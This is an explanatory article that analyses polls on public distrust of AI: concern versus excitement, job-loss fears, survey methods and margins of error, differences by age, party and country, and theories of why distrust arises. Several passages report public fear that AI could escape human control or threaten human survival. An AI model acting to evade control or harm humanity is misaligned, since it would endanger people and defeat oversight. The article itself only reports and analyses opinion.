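# Public distrust of AI and the fears of mass unemployment, surveillance and AI in war

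## What do Americans say about AI when pollsters ask?

Many people distrust artificial intelligence (AI), meaning they are unwilling to rely on AI systems or on the companies and governments that build, use and regulate them. AI is software that does tasks people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing a letter or recognising a face. Its best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In most recent American surveys, more people expect harm from AI than expect good, even though most Americans now use it.

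Three fears recur in the debate. Many people expect AI to take over so much paid work that large numbers end up unemployed and poor. Others fear surveillance, because software can sift a whole population's camera footage, messages and location records, which no human staff could do. The third fear is that armed forces might let machines choose whom to kill in war. A newer worry in the polls is that AI could slip out of human control and harm humanity. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe this as once the stuff of science fiction and now a more pressing concern.

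### Concern, distrust and salience

News stories about AI polls tend to conflate concern, distrust and salience. Concern is an expectation or feeling that AI will do harm, and pollsters usually measure it against excitement or expected benefit. Distrust is an unwillingness to rely on AI systems or on those in charge of them. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take on it.

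Many Americans who worry about AI still use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, yet 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about. In the September edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

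Far fewer Americans rank AI as a top issue than worry about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters were in both groups. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since voters whose top two issues are the cost of living and health care may still worry a good deal about AI.

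For concern, the series that reporters cite most comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six waves, in per cent:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
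|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the eight months after December 2022. Concern rose 14 points, while the middle answer fell ten and excitement fell five. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, but the timing alone cannot show why opinion changed.

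Pew changed its method twice during these years. In 2021 it opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", and after June 2024 it added some telephone interviews to its survey, which had been entirely online. Neither change happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, so neither could have caused the jump. The total has been flat since then, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that concern rose among adults under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64.

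### How pollsters find respondents

Pew surveys a probability sample, in which people are selected at random and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Many cheaper polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed themselves up to take surveys. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of his comparison of AI surveys, citing one in which a fifth of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its own panel and got 3%.

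Even when a poll selects people at random, most of them may not take part. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC, starts from a list that covers about 97% of American households. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for its July poll, 24.9% of the households it approached joined the panel and 29.7% of the members it invited completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a response rate of 7.4%. The centre then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, gender, region, race, education and vote in 2024.

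Weighting corrects only the imbalances that those traits capture. If people who dislike technology also avoid surveys, regardless of age or education, the published figures will understate that dislike, and the margin of error won't account for it. This risk is plausible in polls about AI, since 1,112 of the 1,165 July respondents answered online. In Quinnipiac's telephone interviews, which provide a partial check, a majority also expected AI to do more harm than good.

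Opt-in polls are not always far off. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew asked a similar question in February but also offered "not sure" as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The extra option barely changed the "too fast" share, but the other two shares were smaller. YouGov (2026), whose panel is opt-in, found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. About three weeks later, its figures ranged from 59% among independents to 71% among Democrats, so the overall share must have been below 71%. About two-thirds saying "too fast" is a fair summary of all four polls.

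### Sampling error, with one example worked through

Even a perfect random draw differs from the population by luck. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, usually at 95% confidence: if they repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of interviews and p is the share who give a particular answer. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest.

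*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the AP-NORC sample as 2,140 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of at most 2.1 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.25/2,140)). AP-NORC reports a margin of 2.9 points.

Weighting and sample design account for the difference. If too few young men answer, the pollster counts each one who did as, say, two people, so any quirks in their answers affect the total twice as much. The design effect measures the precision lost through weighting and sample design. It is the square of the ratio of the reported margin to the simple one, here (2.9/2.12)², or about 1.9. The 2,140 interviews are therefore about as informative as a simple random sample of 1,100 people.

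A larger sample does not always reduce the margin of error by much. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for June reports 3,040 interviews and a margin of 2.8 points, barely smaller than September's. The centre had deliberately interviewed 1,022 Jewish adults, far more than their share of the population, and then had to weight their answers down to match that share.

None of this changes the finding on pace, because 64% minus 2.9 points is still a clear majority. Small changes over time are less certain, since both polls in the comparison have error. Pew reports a margin of ±1.8 points for June 2026. If its earlier polls were about as precise, the margin on a change between two polls is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

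The 14-point jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 is more than five times that. The one-point rise before it and every change in concern since 2023 are within the margin of error. The drop in excitement from 15% to 10% exceeds the margin. The further slip from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026 is borderline, because margins are narrower for shares this small but rounding could account for half of the change.

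The 2.5-point threshold may be slightly too strict, because Pew draws on the same panel each time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why this matters for its own surveys, in which 1,241 people took part in both February–March and June–July. People's answers in the two waves resemble each other, so a formula that assumes two separate samples overstates the noise. Even when Annenberg compared each person's own answers, it found no significant change in the share expecting AI to be bad for the country.

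### Five ways of asking

In November 2026, Roser, of the data site Our World in Data, compared five surveys with probability samples to see whether the negative picture depends on Pew's wording. They were Pew's, Annenberg's, Quinnipiac's from March, the survey by Gallup and Bentley University behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the survey Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words, and the results are in per cent.

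| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | "More concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned" or equally both? | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm than good, equal amounts, or more good than harm? | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Over the next 10 years, "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be…?" | 39 | 35 | 18 |
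| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | In "your day-to-day life", will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good"? | 55 | none | 34 |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57 | none | 42 |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the ratio varies widely. It is almost six to one in Pew's survey and less than one and a half to one in the ABC poll.

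Most of that spread seems to come from the middle answer. When pollsters offer one, between 35% and 52% of people choose it and the positive share is at most 18%. When they don't, the positive share is 34% or 42%. The negative share varies much less. It is 18 points higher on the ABC question than on Gallup's, while the positive share is 33 points higher, as if people with mixed feelings leaned nearly two to one towards "good" once they had to choose. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found a similar pattern. A majority of Americans chose its "mixed" answer, while 35% were negative and 10% positive.

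These are separate polls with different wording and dates, so the two-to-one figure is rough. A survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, would provide a more reliable comparison.

People in the middle may be both concerned and excited about AI rather than indifferent. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, and 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. The imbalance was much greater for strong feelings, with 38% very concerned and 6% very excited. Similarly, in the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

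Roser's title, "No matter how you ask", is right for broad questions about AI in these five surveys, but not for some narrower ones. When the ABC pollsters asked whether AI is good or bad for the respondents personally, the answers split 50% to 49%. Pew found a smaller gap between personal and societal expectations in February. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 16% expected a positive impact on society over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one, compared with 23% and 31% for themselves. Answers also varied by topic when Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 57% to 16% on medical research, while views were most negative on personal privacy and data security, with 6% optimistic and 69% pessimistic.

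Americans can also split evenly on a broad question. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether AI programs "like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America, and 41% said good and 40% bad. When it asked the same question in July, 48% said good and 28% bad. The poll leaves out adults who are not registered to vote, and it names a product that many people use and may like. Its margin of error of 3.1 points is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,000 interviews, so it seems not to account for weighting. The poll is also older than Roser's five, and opinion may have become more negative in between.

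Gallup and Quinnipiac both found a recent rise in the share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI. Gallup's figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39%. Quinnipiac's rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September. The rises of eight and eleven points are too large for sampling error, yet Pew's concern figure rose only two points over roughly the same year. Perhaps people who already felt uneasy came to expect actual harm, a change that Pew's question would not measure. "Flat since 2023" describes answers to Pew's question but not American opinion of AI in general.

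### From hacking to extinction

ABC's pollsters asked respondents how great a risk they saw of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The jobs figure is close to the 71% who told Pew in June that AI would mean fewer jobs over 20 years. Smaller shares saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI (62%), that economic inequality would grow (54%) and that humans would go extinct (33%).

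The top and bottom of the ranking are clear, but job loss and lost decision-making are only three points apart, too close to rank with much confidence. ABC News reports no item on surveillance or war, so those fears can't be ranked against the others. Fewer people expected benefits, with 34% seeing a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

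A third of the population sees a high risk of human extinction. That is a lot of people, but less than half the 73% reported in headlines about a Quinnipiac poll two weeks earlier. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned.

The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Concern depends on both how likely a person thinks an event is and how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can reasonably be very concerned, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to report concern, because respondents need only think the event possible. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore shows that most Americans take the idea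 seriously enough to be uneasy about it, but not how probable they think it is.

The ABC question comes closer to measuring probability but still doesn't measure it, because respondents may disagree about what counts as a high risk. One may call a 50% risk high, while another may say the same of 5% because everyone's life is at stake. Jain's poll asked voters about likelihood more directly, and its 27% is the lowest of these figures. The highest comes from a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Fewer people agree with stronger claims about the risk, so a figure for "Americans who fear extinction" is hard to interpret without the question's wording.

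Concern about survival can be a fear of people misusing AI rather than of AI acting on its own. In the same September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

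## Who is most worried, and how do countries differ?

Older Americans used to worry about AI much more than younger ones. In 2021, when Pew first asked its question about AI in daily life, 43% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 31% of adults under 30. By June 2026 both groups stood at 55%. McClain and Park give the share who were more concerned in each wave, in per cent:

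| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 55 |

An age group has a wider margin of error than the whole sample. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of respondents, their margin is around four points, and the margin on a change between two waves is nearly six. The 16-point rise since 2024 is far larger than that, but the four-point gap between under-30s and people aged 30 to 49 in 2026 could be chance.

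Some of the 24-point rise in concern comes from turnover, because people aged 25 to 29 in 2021 have since left the youngest group and teenagers have entered it. But the newcomers make up only about five-twelfths of the group. If everyone else had kept the same opinion, the newcomers would have to be 58 points more concerned than the people they replaced to account for the rise. A gap that large is hardly believable, which means many young adults must have changed their minds.

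Fear of job losses is probably one reason young adults worry about AI. The share of people under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while it rose only three points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park note that young adults are also the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, and that they largely expect it to make creativity and human connection harder to find.

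### Party, sex, education and income

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* puts the Republican figure for 2025 at 50%, which implies about 59% in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

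Concern among Democrats rose 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, so the change of president in January 2025 can't explain most of the rise, though it may have contributed. The change fits better with the shift in trust in the government as a regulator. By February 2026, Democrats had become the party with less confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

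There is less recent evidence on sex, education and income, and some of it conflicts. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that women in many countries were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. It also found that people with less education were generally more concerned and had heard less about AI. Pew's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025) found that American workers on lower and middle incomes were more likely than those on higher incomes to expect fewer job opportunities for themselves.

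Yet in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, college graduates worried most about their jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). They also used AI the most, with half using it regularly. Perhaps less educated people feel more general unease about AI, while graduates see more clearly that it can do their own work. This is a guess, because the polls asked different questions.

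The effect of using AI on opinion is also unclear. People who told Pew they were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Familiarity may ease concern, but enthusiasts may simply spend more time online, and so do young people. The views of American adults under 30 cast doubt on the idea that familiarity eases concern. Most of them use chatbots, yet their concern has risen faster than any other age group's. They are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

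### Bad for society, fine for me

In the ABC poll, 42% of Americans called AI good for society and 50% called it good for themselves, so at least 8% called it good for themselves but not for society.

The gap looks much larger for jobs. While 71% of adults expect AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Gallup).

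Most of this gap can be explained without psychology. If AI eliminated one job in five over the next 20 years, the 71% would be right, and so would the four in five workers who had expected to keep their jobs. Many older workers will also have retired by then. The polls also differ, since Gallup asked workers about technology in general and Pew asked all adults about AI.

The eight-point gap in the ABC poll is better evidence of a real difference in outlook, because the same people answered both questions. They may judge AI in their own lives from using it and AI in society from the news. People also tend to be more hopeful about their own prospects than about everyone else's, whatever the subject. Or the respondents may have noticed that some harms, such as faked videos in an election, damage a society without harming any one person much.

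### The world in two Pew surveys

Pew's 2025 survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus two separate American samples. The median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, with 42% equally concerned and excited and 16% more excited. Each median is the middle value when the countries are ranked, so Greece counts as much as India, and these figures are not percentages of the world's population.

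About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) notes that only Italy matched the American figure, and that the share was 19% in India and 16% in South Korea. Older people were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. No more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any country.

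*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a later, larger Pew survey, which covered 37 countries. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). A median of 37% were mainly concerned, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Pew had added countries, so the rise from 34% is not a trend. Lippert reports growing concern in some places, and the young account for much of it, as in the United States. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's digest of the figures, names Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia as the clearest cases.

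The question about jobs was new for every country except the United States. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 46% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 13% expected little difference, 9% expected more jobs and 25% were not sure. South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%, Greece at 68%, Canada and Britain at 61%, and France at 60%.

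Nigeria was the one exception, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer, a difference within sampling error. Most countries leaned heavily towards expecting fewer jobs. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure than expected job losses.

Those unsure answers make poorer countries look less worried than they are. In the United States, 86% of adults gave a definite answer, and 83% of those expected fewer jobs. The same calculation with the 37-country medians gives about 68%. Excluding unsure answers therefore narrows the gap between the United States and the median from 25 points to about 15, though this estimate is rough because the medians come from different countries.

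The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a survey by the Gallup International Association, which is separate from Gallup. The survey asked over 60,000 people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their job, and 36% did. In Pakistan only 13% did, but 52% of respondents there had no paid work and 26% gave no answer. Among those who had a job and gave an opinion, more than half were worried.

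Gallup's survey of 37 countries seems to contradict Pew's. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across those countries. Pew and Gallup published within a week of each other, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the difference. The wording of the questions is a more likely explanation, because someone who is equally concerned and excited would count as an optimist on many questions. The two firms may also have chosen different countries. Both still found high levels of worry in Western countries.

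### South Korea

South Koreans are among the least concerned people in Pew's surveys and also among the most convinced that AI will destroy jobs. АПН's figures for 2026 allow a comparison with three other rich countries, in per cent:

| Country | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | below 21 | 76 | 54 |
| Australia | 53 | 76 | 52 |
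| United States | 52 | 71 | 46 |
| Canada | 50 | 61 | 41 |

The first South Korean figure is an upper limit. АПН lists South Korea, Israel, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh as five countries where more people were excited than concerned, and puts South Korea's excited share at 21%. TechSpot names only Israel, possibly because the lead in the other countries was too small to be certain. If the two shares were equal in South Korea, concern would still be close to 21%.

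So at least half of South Koreans expect AI to eliminate jobs but are not mainly concerned about AI. A person can hold both views by also expecting AI to cure diseases, help an ageing country short of workers and make local companies rich, and can then pick "equally concerned and excited". In 2025, 16% were mainly concerned and at most 30% were mainly excited, so more than half must have given that middle answer or none.

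A country's place in an international ranking of worry about AI can depend on the question. South Korea ranks near the bottom when the question is about AI in daily life, but at the top when it is about jobs.

### Why are richer countries more pessimistic?

Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, points to awareness as an explanation. People in wealthy countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and people who have heard a lot are more likely to expect job losses. In 2025 about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) reports that India and Kenya were the only countries surveyed where fewer than half had heard even a little.

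Low awareness probably explains many of the "not sure" answers, because it is hard to predict the effects of something one has barely heard of. Awareness is less useful for explaining why rich countries differ on job losses. In 2026, 48% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with more than half of people in France, yet Americans were 11 points more likely to expect job losses. Awareness also fails to explain general concern. Within most countries, the young and the educated have heard the most about AI, but in 2025 they were less concerned than others.

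A second explanation is the kind of work people do. Chatbots write, summarise and program, so they threaten an office worker in Sydney more than a farmer in Kenya. TechSpot suggests that the national pattern reflects fear for white-collar jobs. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, which covers an international poll by Public First, also reports that worry about AI replacing white-collar and entry-level workers is especially acute in advanced economies. TechSpot adds that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, which fits this explanation. But greater awareness of AI would produce the same pattern, and much of the difference came from poorer people being unsure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people who know the same amount about AI but do different work.

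Economic growth might also matter. People who expect their country to become richer may expect AI to contribute, while people in a slow-growing economy may expect to lose something to it. This would fit Nigeria and Ghana, where more people were excited than concerned about AI in 2026. It fits the rich countries poorly, because the American economy has grown faster than those of Germany, France and Italy in recent years.

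YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared nine rich countries and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Income differences don't easily explain this divide, since all nine countries are rich. English-speaking countries share news and social media, which could spread the same alarming stories, but the comparison can't show that they did. The divide is less clear in Pew's data, where Britain and France are one point apart on jobs, and Italians were as concerned as Americans in 2025.

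Trust in government to regulate AI varies between countries even more than opinion of AI does. In 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, as did 74% of Indonesians, 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. People who were more enthusiastic about AI tended to trust their government more, but the enthusiasm could produce the trust, if people who see little danger in AI think it is easy to regulate. Trust also need not go with a better opinion of AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, yet three months later the two parties were equally concerned about AI.

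Part of the gap between countries might come from how Pew conducts its surveys. In 2025 it interviewed people face to face in ten countries, all middle-income except Israel, and by telephone in 13 richer ones. Respondents in Australia answered through an online panel, as did most in the United States. People often give more positive answers to a live interviewer than they do online, so the method may have made Americans and Australians look gloomier by comparison. The method can't be the main cause, since about half of adults were mainly concerned in both Italy, where Pew used the telephone, and Brazil, where it interviewed in person.

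None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Awareness is the best-supported explanation for expectations about jobs, mostly because it explains who is unsure. National income, or anything closely tied to it, can't fully explain general concern, because Brazil and South Korea are large exceptions in opposite directions.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% across the 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Nine of the countries were EU members, but trust in the EU was nearly as high in the others, with a median of 48%.

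The News International reports 2026 medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, but these come from only seven middle-income countries. China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, none of which was in the 2025 survey. Comparing China's 27% in 2025 with its 43% in 2026 therefore mostly compares Europeans with South Asians, and doesn't show that the world has turned to China.

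Some of the change may still be real. Fagan says that opinion of China has improved in many middle-income countries over the past year, and that this probably affects the answers about AI. In 2025, too, people who liked a country or the EU in general were more likely to trust it on AI. Few respondents can know much about Chinese or European AI law, so the question may measure the reputation of China or the EU more than respondents' views of their AI rules.

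### What is known about opinion inside China

Much less is known about what Chinese people themselves think. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include China. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) offers one of the few direct comparisons. About half of the internet users surveyed in China agreed that AI might replace their jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States. In South Korea and India, two-thirds agreed.

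A statement that says "might" is easy to agree with, which is presumably why the American figure is so much higher than Gallup's 27%. The survey also leaves out people who are not online, who in China and India are disproportionately old, rural and poor.

Political conditions also limit what surveys in China can show. Foreign organisations need official approval to run social surveys there and must work through licensed local firms, so some questions never reach the public. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and people who suspect that officials could see their answers may keep criticism to themselves. It is fairly safe to answer honestly about one's own job, but not about whether the government uses AI responsibly or watches people with it, so a high level of trust on those questions would be hard to interpret.

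Results from China's neighbours can't reliably fill this gap. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, majorities in most of the Asian publics saw AI as good for society, and commentators often cite such findings when they describe Asia as optimistic about AI. In South Korea, that optimism exists alongside a great deal of pessimism about jobs. If S&P Global's figure is even roughly right, hundreds of millions of Chinese internet users think AI might take their work.

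## Why do people distrust AI?

Researchers, journalists and people in the industry have offered at least seven explanations for distrust of AI. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The technology is unfamiliar | Distrust falls as people use AI and learn about it |
| People distrust the companies and their leaders | Learning about AI does little for trust in the people who run it |
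| People distrust government | Those who trust their government also trust AI more |
| AI threatens people's income | Workers who fear for their own jobs are the most hostile |
| Social media turned out badly | Distrust is strongest towards companies that also run social networks |
| Executives and the press spread alarm | Frightening news raises concern and reassuring news lowers it |
| People object to losing control over decisions | Opposition grows with the authority AI gets, even where AI is more accurate |

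### Does using AI make people like it more?

New technologies often alarm people until they have lived with them for a while, and most people know little about how AI works. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how large language models, the software behind chatbots, work. Respondents chose from three answers and were rewarded for a correct one, but only 24% chose the right answer, that the models work by prediction. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so many people seem to have a wrong idea of the technology rather than no idea.

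Distrust of AI has not fallen as use has spread, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not its main cause. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University polls, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and trust in AI-generated information barely changed. Gallup also found in 2026 that attitudes had soured most among young adults, who are heavy users.

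National totals can hide a difference between users and non-users, because both groups could sour on AI while users remained the friendlier of the two. The March poll has a rough substitute for familiarity. It asked people how much they felt they knew about AI, with these results in per cent:

| | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 40 | 40 | 33 | 22 |
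| Expect more harm than good | 54 | 53 | 55 | 61 |
| Very concerned about AI | 50 | 39 | 35 | 31 |

People who feel well informed about AI are more likely to expect good from it, and also more likely to be very concerned about it. They make up only 14% of the sample, so their margin of error is about nine points, but the 19-point gap in strong concern is too large to be due to chance. People who know more about AI, or at least think they do, tend to have stronger opinions about it, both positive and negative.

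Other surveys suggest that users are more favourable. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, an analysis of a survey in the 27 EU countries, found more support for AI in the workplace among people who knew their own workplace used it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public about a much narrower subject, possible future AI with experiences of its own. Heavier users of generative AI were more willing to see companies build it and less likely to think it dangerous. Neither result shows that use changed anyone's mind, since people who like AI are presumably quicker to start using it.

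Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn whether using AI changes their attitudes towards it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Participants reported becoming more dependent on AI, yet both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. The sample is small and there is no comparison group, but the result looks more like habit than growing fondness for AI.

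In a larger study, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI every day for a month and were assigned different kinds of topic. Among roughly 980 participants, the share who would choose AI as a partner for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, a small effect (0.12 standard deviations). It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those who discussed personal matters and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to discuss anything, but barely changed among those kept to impersonal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). The groups already differed on the first day, so the changes are more informative than the final levels.

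Using AI can therefore change people's minds about the particular thing they use it for. A month of chatting about other subjects did not make people more willing to confide in a machine, and there is even less reason to expect it to improve their opinion of AI's effect on employment or of the companies that sell AI.

### The companies and the people who run them

Some people distrust AI because of who profits from it, a concern that doesn't require understanding how a language model works. They see a handful of companies racing to build a technology that their own leaders call dangerous, and the public cannot vote those leaders out. On this view, distrust is the normal response to people who have a great deal of power and an interest in using it.

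Polls find distrust of the people leading AI, though the amount depends on the question. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI development is "led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Five per cent said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. By September, as an earlier section noted, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pew asked about confidence in technology leaders in general to act in the public's best interests. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans had such confidence in November, a lower share than for any other group the survey asked about.

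The 5% and 33% figures are compatible because people can trust someone without believing that person represents their interests. Most people trust their dentist in this way. Quinnipiac also let respondents give no opinion, and nearly half did. Among the rest, about one in ten said that the people leading AI represented them.

That "don't know" answer also affects how to read one of the poll's most striking results. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said its leaders did not represent their interests, against 29% of those who knew hardly anything. But 69% of the least informed group had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 88% of the best informed and 97% of the least informed gave the negative answer. Better-informed people are more willing to judge the leaders, and their judgement is about as negative as everyone else's. The result therefore doesn't show that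 familiarity with AI causes distrust, though it is some evidence against the idea that familiarity cures it.

Social media may be one source of this distrust. Technology companies promised that social networks would bring people together, but years later parents and politicians were blaming those networks for harming teenagers and elections. Meta and Google, two of those companies, now sell AI. People who regret believing the earlier promises have good reason to doubt the ones about AI. The low confidence in technology leaders in general fits this account, because it suggests that the distrust extends beyond AI.

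The timing fits the social media explanation less well. Adults under 30 grew up with social media, yet in 2021, when complaints about it were already familiar, they were the age group least concerned about AI. Social media might explain why AI companies started with little goodwill, but it explains the rise in concern since then less well. A better test would be whether people who regret their own use of social media distrust AI more, and whether they distrust Meta's AI more than AI from a company with no social network.

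### Trust in government and in other people

People who can't judge a technology may rely on the institutions that are supposed to oversee it. Social scientists call this trust transfer. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) tested it in *Beyond the machine* with a November 2024 survey of 1,040 people in Britain and 2,195 in Japan, all from online panels. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AI, their government, university scientists and other people.

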